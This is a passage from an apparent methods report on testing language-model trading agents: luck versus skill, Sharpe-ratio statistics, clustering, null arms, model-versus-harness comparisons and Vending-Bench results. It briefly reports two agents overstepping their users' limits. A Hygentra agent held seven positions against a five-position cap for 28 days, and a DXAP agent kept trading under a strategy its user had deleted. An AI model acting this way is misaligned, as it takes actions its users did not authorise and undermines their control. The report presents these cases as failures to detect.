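Trading also cost money, and by ForkLog's figures the six agents lost 29.5% on average. Qwen finished 52 points above that average. With a volatility of 5% a day, luck would put the best of six that far ahead only about 1.7% of the time. However, the six final balances have a standard deviation of 34.5 points, which corresponds to a volatility of about 8.4% a day. At that volatility, the luckiest of six should finish about 44 points above the average, so a lead of 52 is unremarkable. Luck is therefore enough to explain the win, but this estimate treats every difference between the balances as noise, so it can't rule out that Qwen had some skill.

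### How many bets an edge takes

Suppose an agent buys event contracts at 50 cents and wins 55% of them, an edge of 5 points before costs. The number of bets needed to detect it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / edge² ≈ 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 785.

The 1.96 is how many standard errors a result must be from zero to pass a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 is the extra margin that gives an agent with a real edge an 80% chance of passing. A tester who only cares about a positive edge can use a one-sided test, which takes about 620 bets. Both bet counts assume equal stakes and independent bets.

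Halving the edge quadruples the number of bets needed, so a 2-point edge takes about 4,900. A Kalshi fee of 1.75 cents per contract cuts the 5-point edge to 3.25 points, which raises the number of bets needed to show a profit after fees to about 1,860.

Skill is even harder to tell from luck on low-priced contracts. An agent that buys at 5 cents when the true chance is 6% earns 20% on its money before fees, but it needs about 4,400 bets to distinguish that return from luck. An agent that buys at 50 cents when the true chance is 60% earns the same return and needs about 200.

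When an agent's forecasts are exactly right, telling its skill from luck takes four times as many observations with Foresight Arena's alpha score as with equal-sized bets. The score measures how close the forecast is to the true probability, whereas a bet makes money on average as long as the true probability is on the agent's side of the price.

The formulas that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov derived for alpha remain useful, but their leaderboard scores are not usable as evidence about the models until a discrepancy in the paper is cleared up. The abstract describes the study as a simulation calibrated to published Brier scores, with live results to follow, while the main text presents the 50 rounds as live.

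### How many years a Sharpe ratio takes

Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, worked out how precisely a track record measures a Sharpe ratio. If returns are independent and come from the same normal distribution throughout, the standard error is approximately

SE = √((1 + SR²/2) / T),

where T is the number of periods and SR is the ratio per period. A daily Sharpe ratio is tiny (an annual ratio of 1 is about 0.05 a day), so the SR² term hardly matters and the error is close to 1/√T. Converted to annual terms, it becomes one divided by the square root of the number of years. An agent with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1, which would be a good result for a fund, therefore needs four years to reach two standard errors.

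| Length of trial | Standard error of the annual Sharpe ratio | Ratio needed for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 17 days | 4.6 | 9.3 |
| 57 days | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| 1 year | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 years | 0.5 | 1.0 |

After four years, this agent has only about a 50% chance of passing the test, because its measured ratio is as likely to be below 1 as above it. It needs nearly eight years for an 80% chance.

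Actual results agree with the formula. In Wang's backtests, each covering about a year, the typical 95% interval for a Sharpe ratio was 3.9 units wide, almost exactly what a standard error of 1 implies. *AI Trading's Alpha Singularity* (2026) compared a trading system called Agora with seven alternatives over 91 days. Agora's Sharpe ratio was 1.5 higher than that of one of them, yet a test on the daily differences in return gave a p-value of 0.42. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this good if there were no real difference.)

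Lo also warns that the usual way to annualize a monthly Sharpe ratio, multiplying it by √12, gives the wrong answer when one month's return helps predict the next. This can happen when a harness values thinly traded contracts at old prices, because price changes then show up in the account's returns late and spread over several periods. The returns look steadier than they are, so the Sharpe ratio comes out too high.

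### Correcting for the number of attempts

The four-year figure is for an agent that somebody picked before seeing any results. An agent picked because it won has to beat the luck of the best of the group. David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed a correction for this in 2014, the deflated Sharpe ratio. As *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), a study of trading models, sets it out, the tester first calculates the ratio that the best of N unskilled attempts would reach on average:

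SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e))].

V is the variance of a Sharpe ratio estimate (Lo's standard error squared), γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For six attempts, the part in square brackets is 1.30, slightly above the exact value of 1.27. The tester then calculates

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃·SR + (g₄ − 1)·SR²/4)],

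where g₃ is the skewness of the returns and g₄ their kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme returns are. A normal distribution has values of 0 and 3, which reduces the last square root to the one in Lo's formula. An agent with many small gains and a rare large loss has negative skewness, so the same Sharpe ratio counts for less, provided that a large loss has already shown up in the data.

An agent with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2 after 365 daily returns would score 97.7%, above the usual 95% threshold, if it were the only agent in the trial. If it were the best of six, the same returns would score 76%.

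*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* shows how high SR₀ can get. The researchers logged every trial in the project, and the count had reached 545 when they evaluated their planned strategies over 139 days. SR₀ for one of the strategies was 0.26 a day, or about 4 a year, far above what any of the portfolios achieved.

The calculation needs an accurate N, but developers rarely publish their failed attempts. If a developer tries twenty prompts on each of six models and enters the best pair in a contest, that agent was chosen from up to 120 attempts. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) describes a system that sends every candidate strategy through a single evaluation program, so none can go unrecorded. Near-copies shouldn't count as full trials, though, and *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) uses an estimate of the number of independent trials instead of the raw count.

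That paper also distinguishes two easily confused lengths. The minimum track record length is the time needed to show that one strategy's Sharpe ratio is above zero, which is about 2.7 years for an annual ratio of 1 at 95% confidence. The minimum backtest length accounts for the search across N variants. It is roughly 2 ln N divided by the square of the Sharpe ratio that luck might produce, which gives 4.6 years for ten variants and a ratio of 1.

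### Why a thousand trades are not a thousand bets

A trader who needs 785 bets can make them in about three months at eight trades a day, but only if the trades are independent. An agent that buys eight cryptocurrencies on Monday morning will probably lose on all eight if bitcoin falls that afternoon, so those trades provide little more evidence of its skill than one trade would.

Barton and colleagues, of the DX Research Group, found that treating each position in their own fleet of agents as a separate observation made their intervals about 2.5 times too narrow. An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of independent observations, so the agents' 6,400 closed positions carried about as much information as 6,400 / 2.5² ≈ 1,000 independent ones. The group now uses the market day, not the trade, as its unit of analysis.

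The usual formula for this is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of trades a day and ρ the correlation between their results. With 20 trades a day, a correlation of 0.28 is enough to produce the factor of 2.5. Making more trades on the same day then adds almost nothing.

Naja and colleagues had the same problem in a study of four agents that their own company, Hygentra, sells access to. The agents closed 2,627 positions in six and a half months, mostly in simulated trading. The best agent earned 0.88 percentage points more per trade than the worst. When the researchers grouped the trades by day, the p-value for this gap was 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

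The same paper reports that the agents' win rates differ with a p-value of 0.0002, and that this difference remains significant after its correction for multiple tests. But the test treats every trade as independent. If Hygentra's trades were as clustered as DX's, the p-value would be around 0.37. Correcting for multiple tests doesn't account for clustering, so a tester has to correct for both.

One practical method is the day-block bootstrap, which Naja and colleagues used elsewhere in the study. The tester draws calendar days at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the trial, and includes every trade from each drawn day. The tester then calculates the average profit, repeats the whole process several thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

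If positions last a week, neighbouring days share them, so blocks of a week or more are safer than single days. For event contracts, the block should be the event, because an agent with 15 contracts on one election has made something close to one bet. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov recommend methods that account for such clusters.

Another reason to count days, besides clustering, is that many trades can come from only a few kinds of market. Hygentra's 2,627 trades cover 208 days with one long fall in the market and one recovery, and only 34 of those days had high volatility. Nobody can use statistics to work out from this record how the agents would do in a kind of market they never traded in.

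### How far apart identical agents finish

Formulas for telling skill from luck depend on assumptions about volatility and correlation. A tester can avoid most of these assumptions with a null arm, which runs identical copies of one agent side by side. Any difference between the copies' results must come from chance.

Barton and colleagues found that results from byte-identical prompt templates differed by about $3,500 on a platform where most accounts started with $10,000 of pretend money. They don't report how many accounts or days this figure covers, so it can't serve as a benchmark for other trials. They treat any difference smaller than the spread between identical templates as noise.

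Small differences in timing had a similar effect. The group ran three pairs of identical set-ups with schedules 15 minutes apart. In each pair, one run made a profit and the other made a loss (−$88 and +$21, +$17 and −$38, +$9 and −$75). If a tester compares two prompts on schedules 15 minutes apart, any difference in results may therefore come from the schedule rather than the prompts.

Wang's backtests also show how much results vary by chance, because many runs used the same model in the same period and differed only in the random seed. Two such runs finished 5.2 points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart, so Wang concludes that one run isn't enough to rank most of the models.

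The evidence supports a stronger conclusion. An average difference of 5.2 points between two runs implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points for each run. If six identical models had each run once, the best and worst would typically have finished about 12 points apart. Wang averaged between one and six runs per model, which brings the expected gap down to about 9. So the 8.7 points between the models is about what six copies of the same model would have produced. (The 5.2 points come from all three of Wang's periods, so the figure for 2026 alone may differ.)

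A tester can also build a random baseline after the trial. Wang did this 1,000 times for each agent, replacing the stock in every decision with a random one from the same sector on the same day. This keeps the market's move and the agent's timing, and removes only its choice of stock. If the agents had no skill at picking stocks, their real decisions should rank at the 50th percentile among the random versions on average, and they ranked at the 54th. Of the 91 runs, 7 ranked above the 95th percentile and 6 below the 5th, while chance would put four or five in each group. If some agents could pick stocks, only the top group should have been larger than chance predicts.

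Barton and colleagues checked whether agents that did well in one period also did well in the next, as they would tend to if skill explained the rankings. The rank correlation between periods was 0.018, which is practically zero.

### Results that DX withdrew

The DX Research Group has retracted three of its own findings because of mistakes that are easy to repeat. One finding, an apparent opportunity to profit from delayed prices in a class of synthetic contracts on Hyperliquid, was the result of a timestamp error. The other two were claims that a particular trading style or version of the agent was the only profitable one. Both failed when the group spent less than an hour checking which days each set of agents had traded. An agent that happened to be active only in a good week looks better than one that traded all month.

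A wider test also led the group to withdraw those two claims. It covered 8 trading styles, 6 prompt templates and 9 cohorts of agents, with intervals based on days. None of these was clearly profitable. The closest was one cohort that averaged +0.23% per position, with an interval from −0.002% to +0.47%. Reporting only that cohort would have made the results look promising.

Testing many definitions of an effect can also produce a positive result by chance. The group tried 35 overlapping definitions and found that one came out above zero, which it described in its paper as "what chance looks like". If the 35 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 83%. The overlap makes that chance somewhat lower.

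Checking a p-value repeatedly can also make luck look like skill. One of the group's p-values stood at 0.0067, later rose to 0.19, and then fell to 0.0277. A tester could have announced a strong result at the first reading or dropped the idea at the second. A p-value is valid only if the tester decided beforehand when to calculate it. If a tester checks ten times at even intervals and stops at the first value below 0.05, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 19%.

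### A procedure for testers

1. Include the analysis in the trial's written plan: the score, the baseline, the unit (a day or an event), the threshold, and the date of the one test that counts. If early checks are unavoidable, divide the threshold among them, for example 0.005 for each of ten. Anyone who wants to try several definitions should publish the results of all of them.

2. Run a null arm with at least five copies, on the same schedule as the agents under test. Five copies estimate the standard deviation to within about 35%, and ten to within about 24%. With only two, a lucky pair can finish close together and make the noise look small. Extra copies on shifted schedules will show how much timing matters.

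3. Count days or events instead of trades, and print that number next to the trade count. Check that the agents under comparison traded on the same days. If they didn't, compare them only on the days they share.

4. Correct for the number of agents, versions and seasons. The deflated Sharpe ratio does this for a winner. For a list of separate tests, Holm's method is simple: with nine tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/9, the next below 0.05/8, and so on until one fails. Naja and colleagues had nine, of which five passed.

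5. Report every run, including positions that are still open. Barton and colleagues warn that counting only closed positions leaves out part of the record, and does so unevenly if one version of an agent holds its positions longer. Recalculate all results at the same fee as well. The fee on their platform went from 0.045% per order to 0.145% and back to 0.055%, so a plain comparison of early and late agents would partly have compared fees.

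Under another of the group's rules, the positions that agents chose to open can't be used to test whether a seemingly profitable signal in the logs predicts prices, because the agents have already filtered the cases. When the group looked at every hour in every market instead, its data grew from 916 positions to 104,780 market-hours.

### When a trial can't run for years

A reasonable objection is that nobody can follow this advice, because four years is longer than any model stays current, and a provider may withdraw the model long before the test ends. Requiring a multi-year trial would therefore rule out every trading result for a language model.

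This is true of claims about a single account's Sharpe ratio. Testers can do better by changing the design, most easily by running more copies of the agent. This averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but all copies still face the same market. If any two copies' results have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten copies reduces the standard deviation by 26% compared with a single copy, and adding more copies can never reduce it by more than about 29%. *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026) adds that accounts that interact are not independent replications, and that market moves link even groups that are kept apart.

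Running copies of an agent is much more useful for comparing two agents than for judging whether one makes money. When both agents trade on the same days, market moves affect both and largely cancel out in the difference between their returns. After three months, a tester may know which of two prompts is better without knowing whether either makes money.

Another option is to make many small bets on unrelated events. An agent that puts $5 into each of 785 even-odds contracts on Kalshi pays about $140 in fees. If it has no skill, it should lose those fees plus the spread, give or take about $140 from luck. The experiment is cheap, but finding enough unrelated events is hard, since 785 temperature contracts would mostly depend on the same few weather systems. With ten unrelated events a day, the agent would finish in under three months, or in about six if it has to show a profit after fees.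 Thin markets may limit how far a result from $5 bets applies to larger ones.

A tester can also measure what the agent does instead of what it earns. Barton and colleagues point out that market returns add no noise to a measure such as how often an agent picks a certain kind of asset, compared with how often that kind was available. They can read such measures in a day, while profits take weeks to assess. Suppose one version of an agent breaks a position limit in 10% of its decisions and another in 20%. About 200 decisions from each are enough to detect the difference, and an agent that decides every 15 minutes makes that many in just over two days. The decisions should still cover days with different market conditions, because an agent may behave well until prices start to move.

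These measures can't establish that an agent is profitable, but some need hardly any statistics. Hygentra's agents were limited to five open positions, and the logs show that they kept to this limit in 23 of 24 runs. In the remaining run, the agent with the highest profit per trade held as many as seven positions and stayed above the limit for 28 days.

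## Separating the model from the software around it

When one of Hygentra's agents held seven positions despite a limit of five, either the model ignored an instruction or the software around it failed to enforce a rule. A tester can't tell which from the account balance, or whether a profit came from the model or the software. To find out, the tester has to change one and keep the other fixed, or change both in a planned way.

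The DX Research Group has the largest published record of trading agents, in the September 2026 paper by Barton and colleagues and an earlier one from April, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*. Both are preprints, and the authors built and ran the systems they study. They conclude that an agent's behaviour depends mostly on the "operating layer", meaning everything between the user's instruction and the executed trade. The group has a commercial interest in that conclusion, because it builds the operating layer and uses other companies' models. But it also reports heavy losses among its own users, which could put off customers.

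### DX Terminal Pro

DX Terminal Pro ran for 21 days from 26 February 2026. Users put real ether, a cryptocurrency, into 3,505 accounts, and AI agents used it to trade 12 memecoins (tokens that people buy mainly as a joke or a gamble). Each trade cost 2.3%, and the event periodically eliminated the weakest token. About every five minutes, each agent chose to buy, sell or wait.

Users set five sliders, each from 1 to 5, for trading frequency, risk, trade size, holding time and diversification. They could also write a strategy in plain language, but they couldn't order individual trades. Every agent used the same model, Qwen3-235B, and the same prompt template, and DX changed neither during the event. The company promised users the "same AI model for everyone" in its release, *DXRG.AI Announces 1,500+ Traders Just Handed $6.1M to AI Agents*.

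Most users lost money. The median account returned 0.49 times its stake, and 16.2% of accounts made a profit. Yet users as a group withdrew 92% of the ether they deposited. Either large accounts lost much less than small ones, or a few winners took much of what the others lost.

These accounts all used the same model, so it can't explain the differences between them, including the large gaps in profit. The sliders explain some of the differences. At the lowest activity setting, agents traded in 2.8% of their decisions, compared with 16.8% at the highest. The trade-size slider moved the typical purchase from about 2% of the available ether to about 95%.

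The link between settings and profit is weaker evidence. In April, Barton and colleagues reported that users who gave exit conditions or changed specific settings were 4.2 times as likely to finish in profit as those who gave the agent a vague goal, such as outperforming. The September paper gives the same ratio but compares these users with the median user. However, users chose their own instructions, and people who write careful exit rules may also be better at deciding how much to deposit and when to leave.

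### Moving one sentence

The tests before launch are more convincing because the group changed the prompt itself. It wrote 24 revisions in about three weeks and compared versions on 3,000 recorded situations, keeping the market, portfolio and user settings the same.

Barton and colleagues moved the sentence about the 2.3% fee on every trade from the eighth paragraph of the agents' prompt to the first. The model, wording and market stayed the same, but the share of the agents' reasoning that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%. Agents that read about fees first often refused to trade. Fees were the main reason for 32.5% of decisions to wait, and this fell below 10% after the group put the fee next to the tokens' typical daily price moves of 10 to 50%.

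The group's prompt had suggested numbers for how often agents at each activity setting should wait, and the model treated them as targets. Agents at the highest setting then traded in 8.3% of their decisions, while those at the middle setting traded in 10.7%. Replacing the numbers with comparative wording restored the intended order.

Comparing two models with either of these prompts would partly have measured how each model reacts to an early warning or a loose number. Testers should therefore try a few harmless rearrangements of the prompt before attributing a difference in results to the models.

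### DXAP and the human traders

The group's second system, DXAP, opened in June 2026. Its users created between 500 and 599 agents to trade perpetual futures at Hyperliquid's live prices, with about 100 active at a time. Most agents had paper accounts of $10,000, while a few users let theirs trade small amounts of real money. By 15 August the agents had completed 231,638 turns, each a full cycle of reading, calling tools and deciding. They lost $217,000 between 8 June and 26 July at a common fee rate, in a simulator whose errors were mostly in their favour.

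Barton and colleagues compared the agents with human traders on Hyperliquid whose accounts held $1,000 to $100,000. The agents made money on 41% of their completed trades and the humans on 50%, although both typically held positions for about two hours. Over a week, 15% of the agents were ahead, compared with 53% of the humans.

The 41% covers only four days and 353 trades. The trades aren't independent, so the simple standard error of 2.6 points, which would put the gap well beyond chance, is too small. Multiplying it by the group's own clustering factor of 2.5 leaves a gap of only about 1.4 standard errors. The agents also bet on rising prices in 78% of their trades, compared with 60% for the humans, so four days of falling prices would have hurt them more. The human sample came from a leaderboard, which may have favoured better traders.

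### The symbols on the list

At each turn, DXAP's harness displayed nine symbols: the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three with the highest trading volume. The agents opened 46.5% of their positions in displayed symbols, which made up only 8.9% of those available. This alone doesn't show that the display influenced their choices, because the agents might have looked for large price moves anyway.

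Barton and colleagues separated the two explanations with a regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. The third- and fourth-biggest gainers are usually very similar, but the harness listed the third and not the fourth. If agents only preferred gainers, their interest should decline smoothly from one rank to the next, so a sudden drop between third and fourth must come from the list.

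The agents chose the third-ranked gainer 290 times and the fourth-ranked one 160 times, a ratio of 1.81. Adjusting for the general decline across ranks lowers the ratio to 1.75, with an interval from 1.49 to 2.06. The true effect could be larger, because a fourth-ranked gainer may still appear on the list for its trading volume. The estimate applies only at the boundary between third and fourth place, so it can't be used to predict what agents would do with a list of thirty symbols.

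This is the best causal evidence in the DXAP record, but it concerns which symbols agents chose, and the effect on profit was small. The group estimates the cost of re-routing those choices at $0 to $17,000. Even so, the same model will make different trades if its harness lists the top ten gainers instead of the top three.

### Leverage and automatic exits

Leverage rose by 0.425 with each step up DXAP's risk slider, or by 1.7 from the lowest setting to the highest. When users specified a leverage in their strategy, the agents followed it closely. Leverage did not vary with market volatility. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by recent volatility, and the median leverage was 5 times in all six.

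Keeping leverage constant makes the risk very uneven. In the calmest group, hourly volatility of 0.31% amounts to about 1.5% a day, or 7.5% of the collateral at five times leverage. In the most volatile group, the daily figure is 43% of the collateral. The exchange liquidated 0.7% of positions in the calmest group and 4.3% in the most volatile.

The group blames the configuration for this. But although users' settings varied a great deal across the two fleets, the model hardly varied, and 86 of the 91 agents active on 22 July used qwen3.7-plus. We therefore can't tell from the record whether another model in the same harness would have reduced its leverage in volatile markets. This is the main weakness in the claim that the harness matters more than the model.

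The group also recalculated each position with an automatic stop after a 2% loss and an automatic target at a 4% gain. This added 39 basis points per position, or 0.39%, with an interval from 0.21% to 0.57%. The 205 liquidated positions gained 7.17% each on average, which accounts for

7.17% × 205 / 6,400 ≈ 0.23%

of the improvement. The other 0.16% came from ordinary positions. The rule reduced losses without making the agents profitable, and none of the 16 exit rules that the group tried produced a profit. A real stop order can also fill below its trigger price in a fast fall, which this kind of calculation may miss.

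At some point within 24 hours, 43% of positions were at least 3% ahead, and about half of those lost money. The group believes this shows that agents waste good opportunities, but volatility alone could produce the 43%. If prices move at random with daily volatility σ, the chance of touching a 3% gain within a day is roughly 2 × [1 − Φ(3%/σ)], where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaged over the six volatility groups, this chance is 42%, about the same as the agents' rate.

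Software faults can also leave positions without protective orders. In one 48-hour window, 24 of 35 new positions had no protective order because the harness hit a quota error and didn't retry. On a leaderboard, losses on those positions would look like poor risk management by the model.

### Deleted instructions

DX's two systems offered the same five sliders but handled conflicts between the sliders and the user's text differently. In DX Terminal Pro, agents at the lowest activity setting traded in 1.51% of decisions, and in only 3.95% when the user's text encouraged trading. In DXAP, the text often overrode the frequency slider. Barton and colleagues attribute the difference to the operating layer, but the model also changed between the two systems and may have contributed.

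One DXAP agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and it still cited that strategy three weeks later. The group lists this as a danger of agent memory. This is a single case, but if an agent's notes still contain the old instructions, replacing the prompt doesn't fully replace what the model reads. Before comparing two prompts, a tester should clear the memory or start every copy with the same notes.

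### Replaying 416 situations with three models

To compare Claude Fable 5 and two versions of Qwen3.7, the DX group kept the harness fixed and replayed 416 situations captured from its live agents over seven days. The group scored each choice by its regret, the difference between the choice's return and the best return available in hindsight.

Average regret ranged from 2.633% to 2.644% across models, and no model differed significantly from the best one. That 0.011-point gap is much smaller than the 0.39 points from automatic exits. Running costs differed much more, at $8.25 for qwen3.7-plus and $203.61 for Claude Fable 5.

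In a second test, the group removed the option of doing nothing and gave each model the same situation three times. Claude Fable 5 changed the symbol or direction it chose in 35% of cases, and the Qwen models did so in roughly 90 to 95%. The choices ranked between the 49th and 51st percentiles of those available, so consistent choices were no better than inconsistent ones.

These percentiles also limit what we can conclude from the tie in regret. If no model picks better than chance, the test can't show which has more skill, and the same models might differ on a task where skill is possible. Seven days also give few independent observations, and two of the three models come from one family.

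A replay tests each decision separately, so it can't show how their effects accumulate. A live agent that reverses a decision has to close one position and open another, and pays fees each time. Seeing its open position might also make it more consistent. The recorded portfolios and notes came from agents that mostly ran on Qwen, whereas Claude Fable 5 would have built up different ones.

### Agent Market Arena

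In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) varied both the model and the software around it. Their benchmark, Agent Market Arena, paired four agent frameworks with five models, giving 20 combinations. A framework is the part of the harness that organises the model's work. InvestorAgent is a single agent with a memory. TradeAgent has the model play analysts, researchers, a trader and a risk manager in turn. HedgeFundAgent combines the opinions of sixteen sub-agents, some modelled on famous investors, and DeepFundAgent combines market analysis with a memory of past decisions.

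In August and September 2025, every combination of model and framework received the same prices and news summaries and made one simulated trading decision a day for each of four assets. Qian and colleagues conclude that the framework affected returns much more than the model did.

HedgeFundAgent accounts for much of this result. Its returns, volatility and drawdowns are identical to two decimal places for all five models, which makes the model look irrelevant. Either the five versions made the same decision every day, or someone copied one set of results into all five rows.

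As a check, the table below splits the variation in the published returns into differences between framework averages, differences between model averages, and a remainder. The last three columns leave out HedgeFundAgent.

| Asset | Framework share, all four | Framework share, three frameworks | Model share, three frameworks | Remainder, three frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 71% | 51% | 10% | 40% |
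| BioMarin | 83% | 33% | 36% | 31% |
| Bitcoin | 34% | 18% | 46% | 36% |
| Ether | 86% | 27% | 6% | 67% |

Without HedgeFundAgent, the framework still matters more than the model for Tesla and ether, but the model matters more for bitcoin, and the two matter about equally for BioMarin. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general claim that frameworks matter more.

The remainder includes chance and interaction, which means that a model's effect depends on the framework. On Tesla, GPT-4.1 was the best model in InvestorAgent, with a gain of 40.8%, and the worst in TradeAgent, with a loss of 38.7%. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the worst in InvestorAgent and the best in TradeAgent. Each combination ran only once, so nobody can tell how much of this reversal was luck. (None of the 20 beat simply holding Tesla, which returned 46.9%.)

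Studies outside trading also disagree about whether the model or the harness matters more. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models. They cite a coding benchmark on which six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one standard harness, while changing the harness raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points. But *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, attributes 58% of the variance in scores to the model and 12% to the harness.

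These shares depend heavily on which models and harnesses the researchers compare. The model will look unimportant if the comparison uses six models of nearly equal ability or includes one very bad harness. On one of the medical environments, the harness effect was 0.64 times the model effect across five models, but 1.45 times across three of those five. Testers should therefore measure the effect for the models and harnesses they are considering instead of relying on a percentage from another comparison.

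### A two-by-two example

Suppose a company upgrades both the model and the harness of its trading agent. The old agent lost 4% in a month, and the new one earns 9% in the same market. The company will probably announce that the new model added 13 percentage points. To check this, a tester also runs the old model in the new harness and the new model in the old harness.

| | Old harness | New harness |
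|---|---|---|
| Old model | −4% | +1% |
| New model | −2% | +9% |

The new model adds 2 points in the old harness and 8 in the new one, for an average of 5. The new harness adds 5 points with the old model and 11 with the new one, for an average of 8. The interaction is the difference between the model's two effects, 8 − 2 = 6 points. The whole improvement is then

13 = 2 (model alone) + 5 (harness alone) + 6 (both together).

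The last 6 points belong to neither part. Perhaps the new harness includes a research tool that only the new model uses well.

HKU Business School's currency trial used the same harness for every model, so it covers only one column of this table. That is a fair way to rank models for use in that harness, but the ranking may change in another.

Barton and colleagues tested whether models could construct a valid cryptocurrency swap, and report results for three of the four combinations of model and harness. Claude 4 succeeded 87% of the time, Claude 4.6 succeeded 96% of the time, and Claude 4.6 with DX's harness improvements reached 99.9%. The group emphasizes the gain from the harness, although the newer model removed 9 of the original 13 percentage points of failure. They don't report a result for Claude 4 with the improved harness, so we can't tell whether the harness alone would have been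 enough to reach 99.9%.

Each cell needs several copies. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for trading strategies written by language models, reports that identical models trading directly chose very different actions from run to run, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. Wang's backtests imply a standard deviation, s, of about 4.6 points for a single run. With n copies per cell, the standard error is s/√n for the average model effect and 2s/√n for the interaction.

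With five copies per cell, the standard errors are 2.1 points for the average effects and 4.1 for the interaction. The model's 5-point effect and the harness's 8-point effect would both be distinguishable from chance, but the 6-point interaction would not. Detecting the interaction with 80% probability would take 19 copies per cell, or 76 accounts in total.

### A procedure for separating the two

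1. List everything in the harness, then fix what isn't under test. Both models should see the same symbols in the same order and have the same tools, limits and starting memory. Limits need particular care because they can change returns without changing forecasts. *TrustTrade* (2026), for example, found that trading agents built on GPT-4o-mini had higher returns and larger drawdowns when they invested the full amount instead of part of it.

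2. Give both models the same amount of prompt development. A prompt that engineers revised 24 times while watching Qwen may suit Qwen better than its competitors. If equal tuning costs too much, the report should name the model used during development.

3. Replay recorded situations before running accounts. A few hundred situations, each repeated several times, will show whether the models choose differently and how consistent they are. They should cover many different days and include situations recorded with each model, so that neither always inherits the other's portfolio.

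4. Run every combination of model and harness at the same time, on the same schedule and in the same markets. Season 1.5 of Alpha Arena came close to this design, but the four competitions, as ForkLog describes them, differed in several ways at once, so they can't show which change mattered. Testers should also log the running costs. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a coding benchmark, the harness explained only 0.3% of the variation in success, yet one model used twice as many tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) per solved task in one harness as in another.

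5. Remove one component at a time and run the agent again. In Wang's backtests, agents bought the stocks with the most positive news but earned just as much when the harness withheld the headlines. One rule about cash in the prompt had a much larger effect on behaviour, cutting a GPT-based agent's share in stocks by 30.3 points.

6. Replace the model's decisions with a fixed rule. Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Trading Loop*, describe a system in which language-model agents help set stock weights and cash reserves. When the researchers held cash constant instead of adjusting it to the agents' outlook, the estimated return was nearly the same. Their paper account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, compared with 14.4% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. However, the account ran on the system's rule-based fallbacks, so its gain is evidence for the portfolio software and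 not for the language models.

Removing one component at a time can hide the effect of safeguards that duplicate each other. Suppose a prompt tells the agent to sell after a 5% loss, and the harness also sells automatically at that point. Removing either one may change nothing, because the other still closes the position. If the tester concludes that neither matters and removes both, the agent may hold its losing positions until the exchange liquidates them. Components that do the same job therefore need a two-by-two test, which runs the agent with both, with each one alone, and with neither.

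## Tests outside financial markets: shops, paid work and bargaining

Apart from the gains of a rising market, a trading agent can only earn what other traders lose. An agent that runs a shop or does freelance jobs earns from customers, and a sale can leave both sides better off. In an office shop that Anthropic had its model Claude run, a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. The shop would have made $85, and the customer presumably wanted the drink more than the $100. Profit from such a sale is evidence that the agent found something people want. (Claude only promised to keep the request in mind.)

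Dealing with customers also gives an agent more ways to fail. A shopkeeping agent can grant discounts, promise deliveries or offer someone a job, and customers may flatter it, lie to it or keep repeating a request. On an exchange, an agent can place only a few kinds of orders, and other traders can't plead with it for a better price. A shopkeeping agent's mistakes can take months to show, because stock it shouldn't have bought may sit unsold.

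### Vending-Bench, a simulated shop

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether language models can stay coherent over a long task by having them run a simulated vending machine. Each step, such as ordering stock or setting a price, is simple, but performance often got worse as the runs went on. Models misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, and then rarely recovered. These breakdowns didn't cluster around the point where the model's context window filled up, so a lack of memory doesn't seem to explain them.

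A long task can be hard even when each step is easy. Suppose a run takes 2,000 decisions, the agent gets 99.9% of them right, and any uncorrected error ruins the shop. The shop would survive in only about 14% of runs. If the agent noticed and repaired nine errors in ten, it would survive in about 82%. Success on a long test therefore depends heavily on whether the agent can recover from its own mistakes, which a test of single decisions doesn't measure.

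Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in businesses. The second version of its benchmark gives the agent $500 and one simulated year. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays daily fees. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, this version added dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, and a run uses many millions of tokens.

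The score is the bank balance at the end of the year. Unsold stock adds nothing to the score, so a good player stops reordering in the last weeks, which would be bad for a real shop.

The table combines the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with three newer results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), as of late September 2026.

| Model | Average final balance | Published margin |
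|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | – |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | ± $1,604 |

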